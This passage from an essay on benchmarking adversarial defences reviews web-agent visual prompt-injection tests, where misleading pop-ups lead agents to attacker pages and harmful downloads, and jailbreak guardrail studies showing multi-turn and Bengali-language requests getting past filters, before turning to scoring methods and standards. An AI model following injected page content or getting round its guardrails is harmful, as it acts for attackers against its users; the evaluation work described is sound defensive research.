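*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 360 web pages with misleading pop-ups. Half the pages are for agents that see only a screenshot, and half are for browser agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. The benchmark records whether the agent reaches the attacker's page, whether it interacts with it, and whether it completes the harmful action, such as downloading a file. It determines all three from page addresses, agent actions and server logs, so it needs no judge.

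Each defence was tested on the original pages and then on versions that an automated attacker had tailored to that defence over at most ten rounds. The table gives the share of runs in which the agent completed the harmful action.

| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Screenshot agent, fixed | Screenshot agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | Not reported | 92.0% | Not reported |
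| WARD-2B, a trained detector | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| SnapGuard, which inspects screenshots | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction, which checks each action | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD, which adds examples to the prompt | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all defences tested | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

The adaptive averages are high, at about 92%, but most of the defences had already failed against the fixed pages. Adaptation made the most difference for SnapGuard, which lost most of its apparent protection. Both agents used Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small model. The successful pages also worked well on two other models, with average rates between 83.9% and 94.7%, but neither was among the largest available.

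Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD-2B on their own attack pages, which cut the success rate to 0% for both agents. That result comes from the fixed pages, so it is weak evidence of how the retrained detector would perform against an attacker who adapts to it. False alarms on harmless pop-ups also rose, from 1.1% to 38.9% for the screenshot agent and to 76.7% for the browser agent, apparently because the detector had learned to flag pop-ups in general.

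### Translating the four measurements

| Measurement | Image classifier | Language model or agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Clean and robust accuracy | Harmless tasks completed, with and without an attack, and attack success |
| Cost | Training time, latency, memory | Added tokens, model calls and latency, and wrongful refusals |
| Gaps | Classes and groups of people | Languages, dialects and user groups |
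| Physical transfer | Printed or worn patterns | The same, if the system has a camera or another sensor |

#### Accuracy

A benchmark should report performance on harmless tasks alongside attack success, because a model that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero. He and colleagues add a third measure, the share of user tasks that the agent completes while under attack. This shows when a defence blocks an injection by abandoning the user's task.

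Averages over attacks are as misleading here as they were in DEEPSEC. Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, tested guardrails, which are separate checks on what goes into or comes out of a model. One, GuardReasoner, cut the average success rate of nine attacks on Llama-3-8B from 23.7% to 13.5%. But an attack that spreads its request over several messages succeeded 92% of the time with GuardReasoner and 91% without it, so GuardReasoner offers almost no protection against an attacker who can choose among the nine.

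#### Cost

Wrongful refusals are a problem that image classifiers don't have, since a classifier always gives some label. Zhang and colleagues ran each defence 60 times per agent on ordinary pages, half of them with a cookie banner. DeAction raised a false alarm in 43 of 60 runs with the browser agent and in 5 of 60 with the screenshot agent. The trained detectors raised none but missed most of the attacks.

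Small error rates add up over a long task. If a detector wrongly stops an agent at 1.1% of harmless pop-ups, and its errors are independent, a task with 20 harmless pop-ups has about a 20% chance of ending early. Evaluators should therefore report false alarms per completed task as well as per page.

Extra computation and failed tasks both raise the cost per completed task, and their effects multiply. MELON runs the model a second time without the user's request to check whether it takes the same actions. If the second run costs as much as the first, each attempt costs twice as much. With MELON, Gemini 2.5 Pro also completed 57.7% of harmless tasks, down from 74.2%, so each completed task would cost about 2.6 times as much.

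Wang, Ji and colleagues define added delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the time without it. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that control robots, uses the ratio of the two times instead. A guardrail that checks every action can slow the robot's movements, so the ratio matters for safety too. But a guardrail that stops a task at the first step shortens the average episode and may appear to add no delay. Evaluators should time only the harmless tasks that the agent completes both with and without the guardrail.

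#### Gaps between languages and users

Wang, Ji and colleagues' results suggest that a guardrail may protect speakers of some languages less well. When WildGuard checked incoming requests, it let through 3.3% of 1,000 jailbreak prompts collected online, but 79.7% of 315 harmful requests in Bengali. It cut attack success on Llama-3-8B from 7.8% to 0.4% for the collected prompts, while success for the Bengali requests stayed at 4.4%.

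The first set contains elaborate jailbreaks and the second contains translated requests, so they differ in more than language. A proper test would translate the same requests into every language and have fluent speakers check the translations. It would also need harmless requests, because a filter that handles Bengali badly could let attacks through or refuse ordinary questions, and these errors harm different people.

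Comparisons across dialects and user groups need the same design. Evaluators could ask speakers of several dialects to put the same harmless questions in their own words, then compare how often the defended model refuses each group. With 1,000 questions per group and a refusal rate of 5%, the margin of error for each group's rate is about 1.4 percentage points if each question comes from a different person.

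#### Physical transfer

A web agent's screenshot comes straight from the computer, so printing and cameras don't weaken an attack on it. A physical test makes sense for a robot that reads signs through a camera or an assistant that listens through a microphone, and it needs the same controls as the door camera test. The embodied-agent benchmark tests unsafe instructions rather than altered objects, so it doesn't measure physical transfer even though its agents control robots.

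### Simple objectives or realistic attackers?

Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers working on language models are repeating the mistakes of image research, but under harder conditions. A typical evaluation combines a varied set of harmful requests, an attack that optimises a proxy objective, and a judge. Changing any of these can alter the result, so two papers' results may differ for reasons unrelated to their defences.

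Some benchmarks also treat differences in developers' policies as differences in robustness. One counts reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to avoid it. Such a model can fail without any attack, so its score does not measure how well it resists one.

The researchers propose that some studies tackle narrower problems:

1. Test whether an attack can make the model use a slur, which software can detect more reliably than harm in general.
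2. Train a model to withhold a key unless it receives one particular hidden input. Evaluators then know that a successful attack exists and can see whether a search finds it.
3. Use open models, because companies can change proprietary ones without notice and make a result impossible to repeat.
4. Run attacks and defences in shared software with public leaderboards.

They also set out the main objection, that simple tests may drift away from real threats. Real attackers face whole systems with filters and monitoring, and can look for weaknesses anywhere in them. Image defences that did well against ℓp attacks failed against patches and simple colour changes. People also found some very simple rewordings that defeated most leading language models and that automated attacks had missed. A narrow test is also easy to game. For example, a developer could do well on the slur test by using a list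 of banned words.

The later studies support the part of the objection that concerns attacks. The human attackers in Nasr and colleagues' competition succeeded in every scenario, including those where the search failed, so a fixed set of attacks would have missed real weaknesses. But those scenarios had fixed goals that a program could usually check, with human referees for disputed cases. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the harmful actions in advance and let the attacker revise the pages. A benchmark can therefore fix what counts as success and let the attacker choose how to achieve it.

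This works less well for harms that software cannot recognise, such as persuasive propaganda, which a benchmark would leave out if it tested only what is easy to score. *A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes a remedy with the same problem. Keeping only the 41 requests that judges handled best raised the judges' average accuracy to 70%, but the discarded requests may include some of the more subtle dangers. Benchmarks still need human labellers for such harms.

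Time and computation are the other constraint. Outside researchers had broken large numbers of image defences, but Schwinn and colleagues predicted that they were unlikely to do the same with language-model defences because the work takes too much of both. Nasr and colleagues broke twelve in the same year, but their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The university-led teams in the two 2026 comparisons limited their adaptive tests to 40 cases per model in one study and ten rounds per page in the other.

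Evaluators with small budgets could use the hidden-key model to judge how informative their results are. If their search recovers the key from nine out of ten such models but fails to break a new defence, that failure is some evidence of robustness. Evaluators whose search recovers the key from only two should report that it was too weak to test the defence.

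## Combining the measurements into one report

A buyer comparing several defences will have at least four results for each, and their ranking will usually differ from one result to the next. Benchmark organisers can combine the results into a weighted score, set minimum thresholds, list the Pareto-optimal defences, or publish every result without an overall ranking.

### Three defences without a clear winner

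Suppose three defences protect a classifier that recognises ten types of traffic sign. Inference time is the defended classifier's time per image compared with the undefended classifier's. Worst-class accuracy is the lowest robust accuracy for any sign type. Physical attack success is the share of attempts in which a printed sticker makes the classifier misread a real sign.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Inference cost | Worst-class accuracy | Physical attack success |
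|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1× | 22% | 40% |
| B | 53% | 10× | 15% | 30% |
| C | 47% | 1× | 28% | 45% |

No defence in the table dominates another, meaning that none is at least as good as another on every measure and better on at least one. A is better than B on cost and worst-class accuracy but worse on the other two measures. A is better than C on robust accuracy and against stickers, but C has higher worst-class accuracy. B and C each do better than the other on two measures.

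### How a useless entry can change the winner

Before adding up the results, organisers have to put them on one scale. A common method gives 0 to the worst result on each measure and 1 to the best:

$$s=\frac{x-x_{\text{worst}}}{x_{\text{best}}-x_{\text{worst}}}$$

A's worst-class accuracy, for example, becomes (22 − 15)/(28 − 15), or 0.54. With equal weights, A wins.

| Defence | Robust accuracy | Cost | Worst class | Physical | Mean score |
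|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Now someone submits defence D, with 20% robust accuracy, a cost of 1×, 5% worst-class accuracy and 90% physical attack success. A and C both match D on cost and beat it on the other three measures, so nobody should choose D. But D has the worst result on those three measures, which widens their scales.

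| Defence | Robust accuracy | Cost | Worst class | Physical | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.82 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| D | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

C now ranks first, although nobody has retested A or C. Before D was added, A's lead over C counted for 0.50 on robust accuracy and 0.33 on stickers. Adding D reduces those figures to 0.09 and 0.08. C's lead on the worst class shrinks less, from 0.46 to 0.26. C's developer could therefore take first place by submitting a bad defence under another name.

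Dropping dominated entries before scaling would remove D but wouldn't solve the problem in general. A benchmark needs an undefended model for comparison, and that model usually has the highest clean accuracy. If clean accuracy is one of the measures, the undefended model is then Pareto-optimal however badly it does under attack, and it stretches the scales just as D does.

Fixed end points work better. Organisers could score percentages from 0 to 100 and cost on a logarithmic scale from 1× (best) to 100× (worst). A then scores 0.580, C 0.575 and B 0.470, and later entries can't change these scores. However, the choice of end points still implicitly weights the measurements, and the ranking is fragile, since C overtakes A by 0.516 to 0.508 if worst-class accuracy counts double.

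#### Measures with no common unit

A particular buyer can sometimes work out how much extra computation a gain in accuracy is worth, though critics of weighted scores object that nobody can say how many points of worst-class accuracy are worth a tenfold increase. Suppose a mapping company uses the classifier to label photographs that the public uploads, and pays $20 to correct each error. Computation costs $100 a month with A and $1,000 with B. B prevents three more errors than A per 100 altered photographs, which saves 60 cents per altered photograph, so B saves money overall only if attackers send more than 1,500 a month.

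A company that faced more or fewer attacks would get a different answer, so the organisers of a public benchmark can't do this calculation for everyone. Some harms also shouldn't be priced this way. For example, a lower electricity bill doesn't compensate a group of employees whom a door camera keeps locking out.

### Thresholds for a named use

A buyer who sets minimum requirements can remove every defence that fails one, then choose among the rest on the measure that matters most to them, without setting an exchange rate between the measures. Suppose the undefended sign classifier takes 20 ms per image, so A and C also take 20 ms and B takes 200 ms.

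| Use | Requirement | Defences that pass | Final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car camera taking ten pictures per second | At most 100 ms per image | A and C | A, which resists stickers better |
| Overnight labelling of uploaded files | None on time | A, B and C | B, which has the highest robust accuracy |
| System whose attackers can choose the sign | At least 25% worst-class accuracy | C | C |

Each defence is the right choice for one of these buyers. Vassilev, of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly argues in a presentation on trustworthy AI that organisations can't maximise accuracy and adversarial robustness at the same time, and must set priorities for each system and use.

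Thresholds can also show that no defence is good enough. If the car maker required physical attack success below 20%, all three defences would fail, but a weighted score would still rank one of them first.

The main weakness of thresholds is that a small difference can decide whether a defence passes or fails. With 1,000 test images per sign type, A's worst-class accuracy of 22% has a margin of error of about 2.6 points, so if the requirement were 20%, A's true accuracy could be above or below it. Evaluators should record a pass only if the whole range within the margin of error is above the requirement, a fail if it is all below, and "undecided" otherwise. They should also set the requirements before seeing the results, since anyone who knows the results can choose a requirement that only one vendor meets.

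### Pareto sets and plain profiles

Listing only the Pareto-optimal defences removes options like D without requiring weights or limits, but the list is often still long. If 20 defences had unrelated results on every measure, an average of about four would be Pareto-optimal on two measures, seven on three and eleven on four. Real measures are partly related, so the lists may be shorter in practice, but adding memory to time and accuracy lengthened the FastAT list from six methods to nine.

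Organisers can keep trivial differences from lengthening the list by setting a tolerance for each measure, such as one point of robust accuracy or 10% of running time, and treating smaller differences as ties.

A plain profile gives every result and leaves the choice to the reader. Dong and colleagues did something similar in their benchmark by using two robustness curves as the evaluation criteria. However, a profile takes longer to read, and vendors can advertise whichever column suits them.

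A benchmark should publish the full profile as its permanent record, mark the Pareto-optimal defences, and let readers apply their own thresholds. Organisers who also want an overall score should publish its weights and fixed end points, and show how much the winner depends on them.

### CANARY and scores borrowed from exams

In *CANARY*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to combine 26 measures and submeasures without setting the weights by hand. They turned the measures into scores with item response theory, a statistical method for marking exams, by treating the models as students and their results under attack as answers.

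In a common form of the theory, a student with ability θ answers question j correctly with probability

$$P_j(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

where bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ is how sharply it separates strong students from weak ones. If aⱼ is 1, a student with ability 1 has a 73% chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50% chance on a question of difficulty 1. Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties beforehand, so Sun and colleagues estimated them together by repeated random sampling.

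This has an advantage over a plain average, because an attack that fools every model doesn't help rank them. In the CANARY tests, the DeepFool attack caused errors 99.9% of the time, so its results did little to help tell the models apart.

The method rests on three assumptions:

1. A single underlying ability explains all the results.
2. Each result depends only on that ability and the properties of the question.
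3. A higher ability leads to a higher expected score.

The first assumption is hard to justify for adversarial robustness. Sun and colleagues calculated separate scores for white-box and black-box attacks, and a vision transformer (ViT) ranked third of 15 models on one score and eleventh on the other. There is even less reason to expect cost, worst-class accuracy and performance under physical attacks to depend on one ability. In the traffic-sign example, no single ability could explain why B leads on two measures and comes last on the other two.

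The second assumption is less reliable when a benchmark includes near-copies of an attack. I-FGSM and PGD had error rates of 96.9% and 96.4% and were almost identical on several other measures. A model vulnerable to one will nearly always be vulnerable to the other, so including both counts the same evidence twice.

The final scores also hide how robust a model is. They run from 0 for the lowest model to 1 for the highest.

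| Model | Errors under white-box attack | White-box score | Errors under black-box attack | Black-box score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet V2 | 82.1% | 1.00 | 32.9% | 0.93 |
| Inception V3 | 90.3% | 0.99 | 39.1% | 1.00 |
| ViT | 86.8% | 0.76 | 50.7% | 0.36 |
| DenseNet | 96.1% | 0.67 | 53.2% | 0.66 |
| ConvNeXt | 91.6% | 0.31 | 37.8% | 0.76 |
| MobileNet V3 | 97.0% | 0.00 | 53.5% | 0.35 |

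EfficientNet V2 has a perfect white-box score even though the attacks fooled it 82.1% of the time. DenseNet's white-box score is more than double ConvNeXt's, although the attacks fooled DenseNet more often. The scores apparently also reflect other measures, such as how large a change the attacks needed, but a reader who sees only the scores can't tell which measure accounts for these results.

CANARY also provides a buyer with little information about defences. The published comparison covers 15 standard image classifiers and 20 attacks, and its cost measures are for attacks. The project page still lists ten measures for defences as "Planned".

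### What Auto-ART measures

Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, presents an open-source tool with more than 50 attacks, a weighted score and pass-or-fail limits. Its security score is

$$S = 0.4\,\text{accuracy} + 0.4\,(1-\text{mean attack success}) + 0.2\,\text{certified share}$$

Averaging over attacks repeats DEEPSEC's mistake. In an invented example with two models that have no certificates, the first has 90% accuracy, and nine attacks succeed against it 10% of the time while a tenth always succeeds. The second has 80% accuracy, and all ten attacks succeed 30% of the time. The first scores 0.68 and the second only 0.60, although an attacker who can choose the attack would succeed every time against the first.

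The tool also reports each model's accuracy under the worst norm, which is more useful. Across ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, this was on average 23.5 points lower than accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks. The size of the gap depends on the perturbation budget chosen for each norm, because no rule makes an ℓ1 budget equivalent to an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Talluri also presents the gap as a hidden failure in a model that passes a 40% minimum with 70.69% accuracy, but a drop of 23.5 points would leave that model at about 47%, still above the minimum.

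Before running any attacks, Auto-ART screens each model with two quick calculations. The first, the Robustness Diagnostic Index (RDI), measures how far apart the classes lie inside the network compared with the spread within each class. Among the ten models, it ranked 42 of the 45 pairs in the same order as AutoAttack did. But all ten were adversarially trained, and an undefended network can also separate its classes well, so the index should be tested on undefended and broken models before anyone uses it to reject entries.

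The second calculation is meant to detect gradient masking. It raises a warning if the average size of the loss gradient is above 0.1. A defence whose gradients vanish completely would therefore score zero and pass. The two models with warnings were simply the least robust of the ten. Talluri reports a 92% detection rate on 12 known cases of masking, but he chose the 0.1 limit to reach that rate on those same cases.

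The speed figures are also inconsistent. Talluri says screening is about 30 times faster than AutoAttack, but for the largest network he reports 14.9 seconds for both calculations and 5,420 seconds for AutoAttack, which is more than 360 times as long.

These experiments therefore cover only one of the four measurements, robust accuracy. They don't measure gaps between classes or groups of people, or test printed objects, and the running times are for the testing tool, not for any defence. Talluri acknowledges that the tests use only CIFAR-10 and that the limits may need to change for other data.

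### A one-page report

All four results have to come from the same trained model. Otherwise, a developer could combine B's robust accuracy (53%) and resistance to stickers (30%) with A's speed (1×) and C's worst-class accuracy (28%). The combined results would beat those of all three real defences, but no single model achieved them.

The settings must also stay the same across tests. A purifier that cleans each image once for the speed test and eight times for the accuracy test is effectively two defences. Evaluators can publish the settings for every test along with a checksum, a short code computed from the model file that changes if the file changes. If a method has five training runs, evaluators should choose the run for the physical test before they see any results.

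This template fits on one page. The entries describe defence A, and all the details are invented.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Resists ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255 to image files. The developers make no claim about stickers. |
| Model | Checksum, network, training data, number of runs, and settings used in every test |
| Task | Ten types of traffic sign, 10,000 test images, 1,000 per type |
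| Attacker | Knows the model and the defence. Stickers may cover 10% of the sign. |
| Attacks | AutoAttack, two adaptive attacks in five working days, and stickers designed against this model |
| Clean accuracy | 84% ± 0.7 points |
| Robust accuracy | At most 50% ± 1.0 points |
| Cost | 1.0× the undefended time. Median 20 ms, 95th percentile 22 ms, on a named processor. Two hours of training. |
| Class and group gaps | Worst type 22% ± 2.6 points, mean 50%, all ten types in an attached file. Groups of people: not applicable. |
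| Physical attack success | 40% ± 10 points on 24 signs. Harmless sticker 4%, undefended model 85%. |
| Missing | Rain and darkness: not tested |
| Record | Benchmark version, date, evaluators, links to the developers, and results for every image |

The margin of error for robust accuracy accounts only for the choice of test images. The documentation for HEART, a software library for robustness tests, recommends reporting the clean result first, then performance as a function of the attacker's effort, such as the size of the change or the number of queries. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics* also distinguishes robust performance, measured on all samples, from adversarial performance, measured only on samples the model classified correctly before the attack. A would have a robust accuracy of 50% but an adversarial accuracy of about 60%, so the report must state which one it uses.

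The report should clearly mark any missing result. If C's developer skips the sticker test and the organisers average the three remaining measures from the first comparison, C's score rises from 0.50 to 0.67 and overtakes A's 0.59, so the developer gains by avoiding C's weakest test. The report should also distinguish "not tested" from "not applicable", "did not finish" and "inconclusive", because simply running the test would resolve only the first.

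### What official standards ask for

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks and defences, is meant to establish a common language and to inform other standards and future practice guides. Evaluators can use its terms to describe the attacker in the template.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC deal more directly with assessment in their 24029 series. Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), covers mathematical proofs. It describes how to define the system, state the requirement mathematically, and check whether the system meets it. The outcome is a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result, and a benchmark should distinguish these outcomes when it reports certified accuracy.

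Evaluators following Part 2 also define the domain, the set of inputs for which they assess the network. Its face-capture example mentions faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels that are more than 70% visible. A similar definition for the door camera would show whether a test with sunglasses or a distant face belongs in the main result.

Part 3 covers statistical tests but is not yet a standard. ISO/IEC closed voting on the draft on 28 April 2026. The clauses on a system's life cycle in ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025) would require organisations to:

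1. Document the robustness objectives and how they will measure them.
2. Set thresholds and justify them in writing.
3. Test each kind of disturbance separately where possible, and also in meaningful combinations.
4. Repeat the original tests at any later re-evaluation, and record how the network and its domain have changed.

These clauses let each organisation set its own thresholds, so two companies could follow them and choose very different limits. The draft also recommends, but would not require, checking whether robustness changes when a network moves to hardware with different numerical precision. This advice supports testing a single model throughout, because compressing a network to fit a small device changes its arithmetic, and robust accuracy measured on the original may no longer apply.

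The draft treats robustness as the ability to maintain performance under changed conditions. It classes comparing performance on inputs with and without a given feature as ordinary performance analysis. An assessment of robustness alone could therefore leave out a performance gap between groups on unaltered images, so a benchmark has to require that result explicitly.

### Keeping the benchmark up to date

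Every result needs a version number that identifies the test images, attack code, entry rules and files for printed patterns. Entry rules can change too. Croce and colleagues, for example, said they might later loosen RobustBench's restrictions on models. When organisers add an attack, they should rerun it on existing entries and keep the old scores beside the new ones, so readers can see whether a defence's score fell because the defence was broken or because the test changed.

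Independent teams should rerun the leading entries and a random sample of the others. If they use the same model file, seeds and software, they should get almost the same digital results, though running times will vary a little even on the same processor. For the physical test, they should print new copies and use different signs or volunteers, because refilming the original print would repeat any fault in it. Rerunning the published model checks only the evaluation, so a team that wants to check a claim about the training method has to train the model again from the developers' code.

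Outside researchers who submit a digital attack can send the altered images, and the organisers only need to check that each one stays within the budget and fools the model. For a physical attack, they can send a file for the organisers to print and film, along with the conditions in which the attack is supposed to work.

#### Tuning to the test

Developers will train and select their models to do well on any public benchmark. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions, each with a true robust accuracy of 50%, on the same 1,000 public images. By chance, the highest-scoring version could appear about three points more robust than it is. The error would be smaller, but not zero, if the versions failed on mostly the same images.

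Organisers can keep a second set of test images private, limit how often each team may submit, and publish the number of submissions. A large gap between public and private results would suggest that a defence was tuned to the public images. Organisers should also change the printed patterns in each version of the benchmark, since a developer could train a defence to recognise the old ones. The attacks don't have to be secret, because evaluators also design new ones for each defence.

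#### A cheap first stage

Printing and filming take the most work, so organisers should narrow the field first:

1. Load the model, check its clean accuracy and measure its running time.
2. Run a short attack, and stop if robust accuracy is already below that of plain adversarial training with the same network and data.
3. Run AutoAttack and adaptive attacks on the rest, and calculate class and group gaps from the same altered images.
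4. Test the remaining entries on stored photographs of printed patterns.
5. Print and film new patterns designed against each of the five or six leading defences.

The short attack has to be of the kind the defence claims to stop. A defence built to remove stickers may do badly against small changes to every pixel, so testers should screen it with digital patches. Otherwise, the first stage could reject the defences most likely to do well in the physical test.

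Organisers should also send a random sample of rejected entries through the physical test. If all ten entries in a sample do badly, up to 26% of the rejected entries could still do well, at 95% confidence. If all 30 entries in a larger sample do badly, that figure falls to about 10%.

### The burden on people who build defences

A report that includes four measurements, adaptive attacks and printed objects takes a lot of work. Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that the field already judges defences more strictly than attacks. An attack paper can succeed by breaking one version of one model under favourable conditions, while a defence has to work across many models, datasets and attackers and preserve usefulness, efficiency and sometimes fairness. A benchmark that adds further requirements could discourage researchers from working on defences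 at all.

Zhang supports the wider claim of an imbalance by counting the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security. After he removed duplicates, there were 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers, a ratio of 1.24. This ratio depends heavily on the choice of reviews. With duplicates included, it was 1.40, but leaving out one review of black-box attacks, which cited 172 attack papers and five defence papers, would lower that figure to 1.10. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews don't directly measure how much research the field produces. The count also can't show whether strict evaluation caused the imbalance.

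The argument about unequal standards doesn't depend on the count. Part of the inequality is justified, because a single successful attack proves that a weakness exists, whereas a buyer relies on a defence to keep working against attacks nobody has tried yet. But developers shouldn't each have to prove everything alone. A small university team may have neither a filming rig nor volunteers of different ages, so the benchmark's organisers should run the later stages.

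Narrower claims would also help because, as Zhang points out, readers tend to treat a claim about a defence as universal. If the first line of the report limits the claim to ℓ∞ changes of up to 8/255, a poor result against stickers is useful to buyers but doesn't contradict the developers' claim. Listing the results separately also lets a team publish a promising method with three results and one marked "not tested", which a weighted score or a strict entry rule would discourage.

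Zhang considers the objection that the field needs better ways to deploy defences more than it needs new papers about them. Existing defences often go unused because they add delay, reduce performance or require new hardware. He accepts that the objection may hold in some areas, but argues that defences kept private inside companies don't add to the field's shared knowledge of what works. If the objection is right, measuring delay, performance loss and hardware requirements early could save developers from spending months improving the robust accuracy of a defence that is too slow.

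Organisers can also make the standards more equal by asking anyone who submits a physical attack to list every model, printer and distance they tried, including the failures. A sticker that worked on one of twelve models would then be recorded as one success and eleven failures, and developers could judge how much effort to spend on stopping it.
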